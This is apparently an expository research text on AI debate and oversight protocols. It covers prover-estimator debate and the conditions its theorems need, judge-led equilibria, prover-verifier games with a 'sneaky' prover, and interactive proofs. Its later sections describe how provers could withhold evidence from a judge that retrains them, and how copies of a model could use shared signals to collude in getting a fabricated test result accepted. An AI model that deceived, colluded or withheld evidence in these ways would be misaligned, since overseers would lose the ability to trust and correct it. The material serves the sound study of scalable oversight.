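1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes, and the protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability. The prover earns a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer.
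2. The prover breaks the current claim into $q$ subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol draws a true or false for each subclaim and works out whether the current claim would then hold.
4. The prover gains or loses according to how this result compares with the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim.
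5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2. Once the claim is simple enough, the human judge decides it directly and her verdict replaces the draw.

The rounds count down from $k=d$ to $k=0$, and the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$r^k \, s_k \, (m_k - p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability, and $m_k$ is 1 if the current claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. The prover's call $s_k$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Because $r$ is less than 1, the stakes rise each round and are highest when the judge decides. The estimator receives the negative of the prover's total.

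The estimator gives the false claim that $N$ is prime a probability of 0, and gives each of the ten ranges a probability of 0.1 of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent because they leave no chance that all ten ranges are empty. The prover picks one range, which the estimator considers empty with probability 0.9, and splits it again. If three splits lead to a claim the judge can check with a single division, the estimator considers that claim true with probability 0.999. If the prover says this estimate is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator has defeated the obfuscated argument without finding the factor.

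*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer who wrote it is probably in the same position.

Now suppose the number is prime, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The judge's division will always come out in the prover's favour, so the prover earns 0.001 by calling 0.999 too low, compared with nothing when the claim is false. The gap is this small because a doubt of one in a thousand about each final step was enough to discredit the whole argument.

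### Stability, before and after the correction

The paper's stability condition limits how much small doubts about subclaims can change the main claim. The July 2026 version changed this condition and corrected an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The earlier condition used conditional probabilities, meaning the estimator's probability for each subclaim given the answers to the previous ones. If each was off by at most $\epsilon$, the probability of the main claim had to be off by less than $\rho\epsilon$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so errors had to shrink at every step up the argument. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes pointed out that this seemed to exclude any argument that needs all its steps to be correct, such as a proof.

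The new definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim taken alone. Let $z^*$ be the correct answers to the subclaims and $M$ the rule that combines them into a verdict on the main claim. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, for every error size $e$,

$$\big|\Pr[z_i=1]-z_i^*\big| \le e \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \big|\Pr[M(z)=1]-M(z^*)\big| \le \rho e.$$

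The parameter $\rho$ can now be greater than 1, so errors may grow on the way up, at a known rate.

An argument that needs all nine of its subclaims to be true has $\rho = 9$, because the chance that at least one fails can be nine times the doubt about each. If the main claim needs only a majority of nine pieces of evidence, all of them in fact true, then $\rho = 9/5 = 1.8$. A doubt of $e$ about each piece means $9e$ expected failures, and the verdict changes only if at least five pieces fail, so the chance of a changed verdict is at most $9e/5$. The new definition therefore allows arguments in which every step must hold, but they have a high $\rho$, and the guarantees below weaken quickly as $\rho$ grows.

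The paper shows that this $\rho$ is fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in the theory of true-or-false functions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same quantity and proposes a protocol it calls instance-optimal, meaning that it does about as well on each problem as any method could.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But if the pieces share a hidden flaw, the vote can make a false claim look well supported. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check.

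### Why the estimator has to go second

$V(A,B)$ is the prover's average payoff when the prover uses policy $A$ and the estimator uses policy $B$. The reward ratio $r$ is $1/\rho$. Theorem 6.1 has two parts.

The completeness part assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in a $\rho$-stable decomposition. Then, apart from a small share of questions where these conditions may fail,

$$\text{there is an } A \text{ such that for every } B: \quad V(A,B) \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

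The soundness part needs neither condition:

$$\text{for every } A \text{ there is a } B \text{ such that} \quad V(A,B) \le \frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a slack that a larger estimator can reduce. The order of "there is" and "for every" differs between the two parts, and this is where commitment enters.

A numerical example shows how the completeness proof works. Let $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, so the initial reward is 1/256 and the stakes in the four rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The honest prover tells the truth and always picks the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong. Against a truthful estimator it collects 1/256. Suppose the estimator instead gives probability 0 to a true answer, which avoids losing that 1/256. If it then tells the truth about the subclaims, its two estimates disagree by 1 and it loses 1/64. If it keeps lying,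 stability forces it to be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim. The prover picks that subclaim, and if the estimator tells the truth in the next round, it loses $1/4 \times 1/16$, which is again 1/64. If it lies until the end, it still has an error of 1/64 for the judge to find, at a stake of 1. In every case the estimator loses more than it gained by lying, however much computing power it has.

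The soundness proof fixes a prover and then builds an estimator, which starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some short computation that consults the prover can distinguish these estimates from the truth, the proof uses that computation to correct the estimates, then repeats the process. A standard result on gradient descent bounds the number of corrections needed before no such computation has an advantage greater than $\delta$. The final estimator consists of these corrections, so it works largely by consulting copies of the prover. Since this prover can no longer gain from the estimator's errors, it gets little more than the initial reward, which depends on how often it answers correctly.

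In this argument, "on average" means averaged over the subclaims that this particular prover raises. A different prover would decompose questions differently and might raise subclaims for which the estimator's probabilities are poor. The estimator therefore has to commit after the prover does. The honest prover can commit first because its policy does not depend on its opponent.

The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The paper notes that nobody could run the procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims $q$, so the argument requires a small $q$.

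Theorem 6.2 combines the two parts. It considers equilibria in which the prover leads and each side is within $\alpha$ of its best payoff, with $\alpha$ below $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. Let $w$ be the share of questions the prover answers wrongly. The honest policy would earn at least $(1-2\epsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$, where the $2\epsilon$ allows for questions that do not meet the conditions. The prover's actual policy, facing a nearly best response, earns at most $(1-w)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta + \alpha$. A prover near its optimum gives up at most $\alpha$ compared with honesty, so

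$$w \le 2\epsilon + (\eta + 2\alpha)\,\rho^{d+1} < 5\epsilon$$

when $\eta = \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.

### Would the result hold for other equilibria?

The paper claims the result only for a leading prover, but the same derivation works for a Nash equilibrium between single policies $A$ and $B$. The prover can't gain by switching to honesty while $B$ stays fixed, so $A$ earns at least what honesty guarantees against any $B$. Likewise, $B$ earns at least as much against $A$ as the policy that the soundness proof builds against $A$. These are the same two inequalities as before, so the prover would again be wrong less than $5\epsilon$ of the time.

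But such an equilibrium may not exist, because the theorem treats policies as deterministic functions, and some games, such as matching pennies, have no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise. The soundness proof builds an estimator against one prover function. If the prover randomises among many, the estimator has to do well against the whole mixture without knowing which function it faces, and the paper does not bound how large such an estimator would be. The Stackelberg version avoids this difficulty because, with finitely many policies, a leader always has a best commitment even if nobody randomises.

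The outcome is less clear if the estimator leads. The prover can still earn $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, but nothing now limits what it can earn by lying. In the example with $\rho = 4$, answering correctly adds at most 1/256, or about 0.004, in initial reward. If the prover learns to reach a final subclaim on which the frozen estimator is off by 0.01, that error alone offers a larger reward, and the prover may get it whether its original answer was true or false. An estimator that knew every answer could safely lead, but it would need to be able to factor $N$. For an estimator with limited computing power, the paper proves neither that leading is safe nor that it fails.

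### What the tolerance asks of training

Let the error parameter $\epsilon$ be 0.01, with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ as before. The prover's guaranteed reward is of order 1/256. The equilibrium must be accurate to within $0.01/256$, or about 0.00004, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. By the theorem, the prover then answers wrongly at most 5% of the time.

The bound on wrong answers is $0.03 + 512\alpha$. An equilibrium accurate to $\alpha = 0.001$ would be an impressive result for most training runs, but here it guarantees only that the prover is wrong at most 54% of the time, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. Even measuring such small differences is difficult. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating a policy's average payoff with a standard error of 0.00004 takes about six million debates.

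The conditions on the questions are just as strict. If the prover could lose a full point on each question that has no stable, answerable decomposition, such questions could make up at most about one in 13,000. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of $1/\eta^2$, which is about 650 million. These are worst-case figures, and actual training might need far less.

The tolerance depends heavily on the kind of argument. If every claim rests on a majority of nine true pieces of evidence, $\rho^{d+1}$ is about 10 and the tolerance rises to about 0.001. If every claim needs all nine subclaims, $\rho^{d+1}$ is 6,561 and the tolerance falls to about 0.0000015.

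The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover during training, so that the prover learns from debates against an estimator whose play is close to a best response. It also suggests giving the two debaters different roles and having the estimator state explicit probabilities, perhaps using the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers.

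The paper also claims that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. Where the conditions hold, an honest prover earns about 0.004 whatever the estimator does, so a prover that earns less either has not learned to be honest or faces questions that do not meet the conditions. A high payoff indicates accurate answers only if the estimator plays close to a best response, because a careless estimator can lose far more than 0.004 to a lying prover. Even with a good estimator, a prover that is always right earns only 0.0002 more than one that is right 95% of the time.

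### Replies and tests

Barnes praised the proof, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She told Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. In her view the difficulty was always completeness, since a judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to accept large, fragile arguments when the debaters really could have found a flaw. The July 2026 definition partly provides this by admitting fragile arguments, but the tolerances above show that the rewards for a fragile true argument and an obfuscated false one differ very little.

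Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the protocol needs the estimator to know what the prover knows. He suggested using similar models for both and letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context, and agreed that the guarantee would fail against a much stronger prover. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that it may be unrealistic to assume the two debaters are equally able. It studies proofs with a single prover instead, so the question of which debater commits first does not arise.

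Judges may also be biased. If they systematically rate some claims too high, their judgements may contradict one another, and the prover could steer the estimator into either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself. Irving agreed that such bias could make the outcome unsafe no matter how well the debaters were trained. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters may pursue hidden objectives, for example by revealing information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

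In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol. Both debaters started from the same one-billion-parameter language model and debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, for up to 100 iterations. They report that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Some debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses, while others settled into play that conveyed no information.

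Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, not only to the small scale. But their training game differed from the one in the theorem. Their estimator learned to match the judge's labels for the subclaims instead of minimising the prover's payoff, so the rewards were not zero-sum. The prover also received at most 20 updates, which are very few to reach any equilibrium. The result is evidence that this training recipe fails with small models, but weaker evidence about whether debaters that did reach the equilibrium would be truthful.

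*debate with self play best of n optimization* tests ordinary debate on programming, puzzles and formal mathematics, improving a debater by sampling several outputs and keeping the best. Optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. A fixed critic commits first, so most of the benefit came from an order of commitment for which prover-estimator debate has no proof. The order should matter more once proposers learn to obfuscate, but picking the best of a few samples may be too weak an optimisation method to teach them to do so.

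## Proofs in which the judge is a player: eight orders of play compared

In the proofs so far, the judge's rule was part of the protocol. Someone still has to find a good rule, and when a model replaces the human judge, a laboratory usually does this by training the model. The judge then has its own policy and payoff, and the outcome depends on whether it commits to its policy before or after the agents commit to theirs.

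Anil and colleagues study this problem with one agent, the prover, and a judge. The judge tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends a single message and tries to get the answer "yes" whether or not it is true, so the two cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the correct answer (1 for yes), $z$ the prover's message and $p_v$ the probability that the judge assigns to an answer. The losses, which the players try to minimise, are

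$$L_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)\big], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(1 \mid x,z)\big].$$

A player's loss is 0 if the judge is certain of the answer that player wants, 0.69 if the judge gives it a 50% probability, and infinite if the judge rules it out.

The players can fix their policies simultaneously, or either can go first. The question and its correct answer can arrive before, between or after these choices, which makes eight orderings. Anil and colleagues assume that a perfect judging rule exists, one that lets some prover win every true claim and no prover win a false one. They then ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium (necessity) and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol (sufficiency).

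| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and prover together, then question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Question, then judge and prover together | No | No | Trivial judge |
| Judge, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Judge, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Question, judge, prover | No | No | Trivial judge |
| Prover, judge, question | No | No | Flooding |
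| Prover, question, judge | No | No | Trivial judge |
| Question, prover, judge | No | No | Trivial judge |

### Three ways to fail

Four orderings fail because the judge chooses a policy after the question is fixed. Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime. A policy of always answering "no" has zero loss, because 91 is 7 × 13. Minimising the loss can therefore produce a judge who never reads a proof and would also reject 97, which is prime. If the question had been about 97, it could have produced a judge who always answers "yes" and would accept 91. A real judge doesn't learn the answer just by reading the question, but a model trained for too long on a few questions can have a similar problem if it memorises their answers.

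For these four rows, the "no" under "Necessary?" seems too strong. A complete and sound rule also has zero loss on the known question, so it remains an equilibrium, but the problem is that useless rules are equilibria too.

Flooding occurs when the prover leads and the question comes last. Anil and colleagues prove this with a small example that amounts to the following game. A coin has landed heads or tails with equal probability, and the question is whether it shows heads. The prover can send a genuine photograph of the coin or a blank message, and the judge sees only what the prover sends. If the prover commits to always sending the photograph, the judge will give heads a probability of zero whenever the coin shows tails, so the prover's average loss is infinite. If it commits to blank messages, the judge can do no better than give heads a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is 0.69,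 so the prover chooses blank messages.

The same reasoning applies whenever the judge depends on the prover for information. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of "yes" that a judge who knows the prover's policy assigns after message $z$. Averaged over all messages, $q(z)$ equals the share of questions whose answer is yes, whatever the prover does. Because $-\log$ is a convex function,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(z)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\big[q(z)\big] = -\log \Pr[y=1],$$

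with equality only if every message leaves the judge with the same belief. The failure therefore depends partly on the choice of loss. If the prover's loss were simply $1-q(z)$, every policy would give the same average and the prover would have no reason to prefer silence.

The coordination problem arises when the prover and judge choose simultaneously. Suppose the prover always sends blank messages and the judge says 50% whatever it receives. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the judge cannot gain by believing photographs when none arrive, and the prover cannot gain by sending one that the judge would ignore. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither player can adopt a useful protocol alone. In the coin game, though, the prover has no reason to want such a protocol, since its loss is lower in the bad equilibrium. Subgame perfection would rule out this equilibrium,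 because a judge who did receive a photograph would do better to believe it, but this helps only if a message settles the question by itself.

### Why the judge should lead

When the judge leads, equilibrium is necessary for a protocol to be complete and sound. In such a protocol, the judge is never wrong, so its loss is already zero. The prover wins every true claim and cannot win a false one, so it has nothing to gain by deviating either. The same argument shows that Nash equilibrium is necessary when the players choose simultaneously.

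Sufficiency depends on the judge moving first and anticipating the prover's reply. Suppose the judge gives some weight to a rule that rejects a true claim whatever the prover sends, or accepts a false one. If the prover best-responds, the judge's loss is positive. The judge could reduce its loss to zero by committing to the perfect rule, since it can expect the prover to reply with correct proofs. So no flawed rule can be part of a judge-led equilibrium. In the simultaneous game, the judge must take the prover's messages as given. If the prover were silent and the judge alone switched to answering "heads" only on seeing a photograph of heads, the judge would be wrong on every toss that landed heads.

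If the judge gives every unproved claim a probability of exactly zero, false claims make the prover's average loss infinite whether or not it proves the true ones. A prover that commits before the question arrives is then indifferent between sending proofs and withholding them. As in the trust-or-check game, the leader can break this tie with a small adjustment. In the coin game, a judge can give heads 99% on a photograph of heads and 1% otherwise. The judge's loss is then 0.01 if the prover sends photographs, and the prover's average loss is 2.31 with photographs and 4.61 without. If the prover sees the question before choosing, the tie does not arise, because the prover strictly prefers to send the proof of a true claim.

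Anil and colleagues also show that every judge-led equilibrium of their game is a Nash equilibrium. This was not true of the trust-or-check game, where commitment held the judge to a plan it would have preferred to abandon. In their game, the judge has zero loss and no reason to abandon its rule, so commitment only selects the good Nash equilibrium from several.

Anil and colleagues train towards a Nash equilibrium and then test the frozen judge, which is a practical way to look for a judge-led equilibrium without the heavy computation needed to train a leader. In one test they train the prover further, which corresponds to the ordering in which the question comes last. In the other they optimise each message directly, which corresponds to the ordering in which the prover has already seen the question. A judge that withstands both tests may be at a judge-led equilibrium.

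They also prove that, in a version of the coin game, the order of play reverses the direction of learning. A prover that treats the judge as fixed learns to send more photographs of heads, because they convince the judge better than blank messages do. A leading prover also takes into account that sending more photographs of heads makes the judge more likely to read a blank message as tails. This lowers the prover's payoff when the coin shows tails, so gradient descent moves it towards sending blank messages.

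### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In Anil and colleagues' game, one prover helps the judge on some questions and deceives it on others. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) divide these jobs between two roles in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They tell a language model to be either helpful, solving a school mathematics problem correctly, or sneaky, writing a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The judge, a smaller model, gives each solution a score $v$ between 0 and 1 without knowing which role produced it. Unlike debaters, the two provers never answer each other, and the judge sees only one solution at a time.

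The judge's utility falls with its errors, averaged equally over helpful and sneaky solutions. Let $h(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the two provers' solutions to problem $x$, and let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The provers' combined reward is

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\big(v(x,h(x)),\, c(x,h(x))\big)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\big(v(x,s(x)),\, 1-c(x,s(x))\big)\big].$$

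The second argument of $r$, call it $q$, is 1 if the solution fits the role. The reward has to satisfy two conditions:

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

So any solution that fits the role gets a higher reward than any that does not, and among those that fit, a more convincing one gets a higher reward. For example, the reward could be $1+v$ for a solution that fits and −1 for one that does not.

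The first condition keeps the sneaky prover trying to fool the judge. If the reward were just $v$, a judge who accepted everything would give both provers the top reward whatever they wrote. If both happened to write correct solutions, the judge would make no errors, and this would be an equilibrium even though the judge would accept any wrong solution. Under the two conditions, the sneaky prover would switch to a wrong solution, and the judge would make an error by accepting it.

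Kirchner and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a judge and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form a judge-led Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover. The theorem assumes that the provers can use any deterministic function from problems to solutions.

One direction of the proof is short. If the protocol is complete and sound, the judge makes no errors and the helpful prover already earns the most possible. The sneaky prover scores 0 with any wrong solution and cannot do better.

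For the other direction, start from an equilibrium in which the judge makes no errors. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, then by the first condition it could gain by writing a correct solution. If it wrote a correct solution that the judge rejected, the judge would have made an error. Now suppose some wrong solution to a problem $x'$ would score above 0. The sneaky prover gains by switching to it, by the second condition if its current solution to $x'$ is wrong and scores 0, and by the first if its current solution is correct. None of these can happen at such an equilibrium, so the protocol is complete and sound.

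The proof assumes that the judge can reach zero loss, which is doubtful for the weak judges that make oversight necessary. Suppose a problem has one correct solution and one wrong one, and the judge cannot tell them apart. The helpful prover sends the correct solution and the sneaky prover sends the wrong one. Under logarithmic loss, the judge's best policy is to score both at 0.5. This is a judge-led equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound.

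The proof also assumes that a sneaky prover can change its solution to one problem without changing its others, which training a neural network rarely allows. For example, a sneaky prover might face two equally likely problems and have only two available policies. The first policy writes wrong solutions to both problems, and the judge rejects both. The second fools the judge completely on the first problem but gives a correct solution to the second. With the reward above, the first policy earns 1 on average, and the second earns $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. The prover therefore chooses the first policy, the judge makes no errors, and the game is at equilibrium. The judge is still unsound, because the second policy would have made it accept a wrong solution.

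Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models do not meet their assumptions. In each round, they train the judge first and then train the prover against it. The judge learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote, so it commits first but does not foresee the next prover's reply as a Stackelberg leader would. They also report that a reward built to satisfy the two conditions worked less well in training than one that sometimes put being convincing ahead of fitting the role.

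### Allowing for errors

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, object that the original correspondence proved by Anil and colleagues depends on an unrealistically perfect judging rule, one that is deterministic and never accepts a false claim. In complexity theory, proofs that never let a false claim through cover only the class NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Proofs with several rounds of messages, random choices by the judge and a small chance of error reach the much larger class PSPACE.

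The usual definition of a valid proof system therefore allows errors. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the largest probability that the judge rejects a true claim, and $\epsilon_s$ the largest probability that any prover gets a false claim accepted. The system is valid if

$$\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1.$$

Hammond and Adam-Day state in Proposition 7 that, with this definition and the original losses, a judge-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. Their example has four questions, numbered 0 to 3, and the correct answer is yes for odd-numbered questions. The prover can send a number, and the judge always accepts 1, accepts 0 with probability 3/8 and 2 with probability 5/8, and never accepts 3. Suppose the prover sends 1 on odd questions and 0 on even ones. Every true claim wins, and no policy available to the prover wins a false claim with probability above 5/8, so the system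 is valid. But the prover can raise its chance on question 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0. The prover and judge are therefore not in equilibrium, although the system would still be valid after the prover's change.

The printed example for the "not sufficient" half contains a mistake. In the claimed equilibrium, the prover would do better against the judge's policy by switching to another available strategy. The conclusion is still plausible, because the original losses are averages and a judge that minimises an average can still do badly on rare cases.

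A simpler case without the prover shows this weakness. A judge has to decide whether solutions are correct, but has time to check only one half of each. Every wrong solution has a flaw in one half, equally often the first or the second. A judge who checks a random half accepts every correct solution and half the wrong ones, so $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s = 0.5$. The judge could also go by appearance. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct and look normal, 36% are wrong and look odd, 2% are correct but look odd, and 2% are wrong but look normal. To minimise average logarithmic loss, the judge should go by appearance 80% of the time and check a random half otherwise. This judge rejects an odd-looking correct solution with probability 0.8 and accepts a normal-looking wrong one with probability 0.9. The two errors add up to 1.7, so the judge with the lowest average loss is not valid, even though the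 judge who always checks a random half is.

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the correspondence by replacing the averages with worst cases:

$$L_{\text{judge}} = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s,$$

where the errors are now those that the two players' current policies produce. The judge minimises the sum that decides validity, and the prover tries to win both true and false claims. In the example above, this judge would always spot-check. The new protocol also has several rounds, so the judge can ask questions. To test whether two networks of points have the same structure, for instance, it can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. A judge who only receives a message cannot do that. Theorem 8 states that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of policies is valid exactly when it is an approximate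 judge-led equilibrium. For two provers that share a random signal, a similar theorem uses a correlated version of that equilibrium.

The proof sets the prover's tolerance for approximate equilibrium at 1 minus the smallest total error that any valid system achieves. If a perfect system exists, the tolerance is 1 on a loss scale from −1 to 1, so a prover well short of its best response can still count as being at equilibrium. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the tolerance had to be tiny for the theorem to be useful.

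Validity is a weak property. A judge who accepts true claims 51% of the time and false ones 50% of the time is valid. One could separate true claims from false ones by repeating the process and counting the verdicts, but it would take about 27,000 independent runs to bring both error rates down to 5%.

A laboratory also cannot compute the worst case over every possible question. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the questions on which the players do worst. The judge commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe training the judge as the leader by making it learn more slowly than the prover and including in its updates a term for how the prover would respond to a change in the judge's policy. Slow learning alone does not make a player the leader. In Anil and colleagues' convergence proof for the simultaneous game,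 the prover learns more slowly but does not take the judge's reaction into account, and the outcome is good.

### Can a human commit to a judging rule?

Freezing a model's weights commits it to its policy, but human judges get tired, change their minds and learn from experience. To commit to a rule, they need some arrangement that keeps their later judgement from changing it.

A company could fix a written standard of proof before any cases arrive and have software enforce it, for example by refusing every code change that lacks a passing test. It could use a public random process to choose which cases to inspect closely. It could also train a model on past human verdicts and freeze it, but the guarantee would then cover the model's rule, not the judgement of the people it imitates. Choosing the standard in advance also guards against a human version of the trivial judge, who sees the case,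 decides which answer she favours and then picks a standard that gives it.

Announcing a judging rule has little effect on an agent that learns only from rewards. If raters are instructed to reject any solution with an unchecked step, but tired raters pass one in ten such solutions, the agent learns to respond to that pass rate. An agent that can read about its overseers might also doubt that they will follow the rule after training.

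In the trust-or-check game, such doubts lower the judge's payoff. Suppose the judge promises to check half the time, but the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the judge is free to do as it likes. The promise then leads the agent to expect only 40% checking. If the agent were always honest, a free judge would never check, so the agent would do better by cheating. The equilibrium is therefore the same as without commitment, with the agent cheating half the time and the judge getting 1.5 instead of 2.5. The judge can make up for the doubt by binding itself to check slightly more than 62.5% of the time, since 80% of 62.5% is one half, and it then gets just under 2.375. If the agent thinks the promise is less likely than not to bind, no promised rate will keep it honest.

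In the prover-verifier game, the effect depends on what the prover doubts. If it suspects that the judge may ignore proofs, it should still send them, because they help if the judge is listening and do no harm otherwise. The outcome is worse if the prover expects the judge to adapt to its habits, because the prover then becomes the leader and may prefer to send useless messages. In the coin game with the judge who gives 99% and 1%, sending photographs gives the prover a loss of 2.31 whether the judge is committed or adapts. Sending blank messages gives it a loss of 4.61 against the committed judge but only 0.69 against one that adapts. The prover will therefore send photographs only if it thinks there is at least a 41% chance that the judge is committed.

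Ordinary gradient training does not make a prover look ahead in this way, because it treats the judge as fixed at each step. A prover that anticipated later updates would have reason to withhold evidence from a judge that its laboratory regularly retrains on the prover's behaviour.

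## Shared signals between the debaters: the case for correlated equilibrium

Nash equilibrium assumes that players who randomise do so independently. Two AI debaters may violate this assumption even without communicating, because they are often copies of one model, and how one copy responds to a question is evidence of how the other will respond. Correlated equilibrium allows their choices to be correlated. How much this changes the analysis depends mainly on whether the debaters' rewards are opposed or shared.

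### Correlation without communication

Two debaters with identical weights can still make uncorrelated random choices. If two copies of a model each pick one of two stories with even odds, using independent random numbers, their stories match only half the time. To match every time and still surprise the judge, they need a signal that both can see but the judge cannot predict.

A common random seed would work as the signal, since two copies of a model with the same seed and prompt make the same "random" choice. The question can also serve as the signal. Suppose both copies have learned to tell one story when the question has an even number of words and another when it has an odd number. Their stories always match, and the choice looks random to a judge who doesn't know the rule. Training could produce such a rule without anyone intending it, if matching earns more reward. Different models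 might pick up the same rule from shared training data, or agree on one while they can still exchange messages.

### The matching game

Suppose two debaters both want the judge to accept a fabricated test result. Each says the evidence is in either log 0 or log 1, and the judge has time to open only one. If the debaters name the same log and the judge opens the other, each debater gets 1 and the judge gets 0. Otherwise, each debater gets 0 and the judge gets 1.

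Suppose the debaters independently name log 1 with probabilities $x$ and $y$. They win with probability $xy$ if the judge opens log 0, and $(1-x)(1-y)$ if the judge opens log 1. The product of these two winning probabilities is $x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)$, which is at most $1/16$, so the two probabilities cannot both exceed $1/4$. The debaters' best guarantee is therefore $1/4$, which they get by each naming log 1 with probability $1/2$.

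With a shared coin, both debaters can name log 0 on heads and log 1 on tails. Their answers then always match, and the judge opens the wrong log half the time, so they win with probability $1/2$.

Now suppose the judge moves first and commits to opening log 0 with probability $p$. The debaters can both name the log that the judge opens less often, and win with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The judge does best with $p = 1/2$, but the debaters still win half the time without flipping a coin.

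| Debaters' chance of winning | Independent choices | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters commit first | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| All choose at once (best Nash equilibrium for the debaters) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Judge commits first (best reply as a pair) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Randomising removed the advantage of committing second in matching pennies, but it does not here, because a blend of two pairs of independent policies is not generally a pair of independent policies. For example, an even blend of "both name log 0" and "both name log 1" requires the shared coin. With the coin, the debaters act as a single player, so von Neumann's theorem applies again and the order of commitment stops mattering.

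In the independent Nash equilibrium, everyone mixes evenly and the judge wins $3/4$ of the time. A judge who commits to the same even mix in advance may win only half the time, because the debaters no longer have to worry about being predictable. The debaters might still mix independently, and then the judge would still win $3/4$ of the time.

A leader could settle such an ambiguity with a small adjustment in the trust-or-check game, but not here. If the judge opens log 0 in 51% of games, the debaters still have three joint replies from which neither gains by changing alone. They win 51% of the time if both name log 1, 49% if both name log 0, and just under 25% if they mix independently. The mixed reply is fragile, because once one debater becomes slightly more likely to name log 1, the other does best to name it every time. Debaters that train against a frozen judge are therefore likely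 to end up naming the same log.

### Teams and leaders

The $1/4$ is the debaters' payoff in a team-maxmin equilibrium, where team members choose independent policies that maximise their worst-case payoff. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the concept for a team with identical payoffs facing an adversary.

No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than its best worst-case payoff, because the adversary plays a best response and so holds the team to the worst-case payoff of its current policies. Some Nash equilibria give the team less. For example, if both debaters always name log 0 and the judge always opens log 0, the debaters get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

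Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) argue in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* that the concept is credible for real applications because the equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. They also study how much a team loses when its members cannot correlate their actions. A larger version of the matching game shows that this loss can be substantial. Suppose there are $m$ logs, the judge can open all but one, and the debaters win if both name the unopened log. Independent debaters can guarantee a $1/m^2$ chance of winning, while debaters with a shared signal can guarantee $1/m$. With ten logs, the shared signal raises their guaranteed chance of winning from 1% to 10%.

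Correlation does not always help a team. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) compares three values for a coalition against one player in symmetric games: the symmetric Nash value, the best value without correlation, and the best value with correlation. Each is at least as high as the one before, but any two may be equal.

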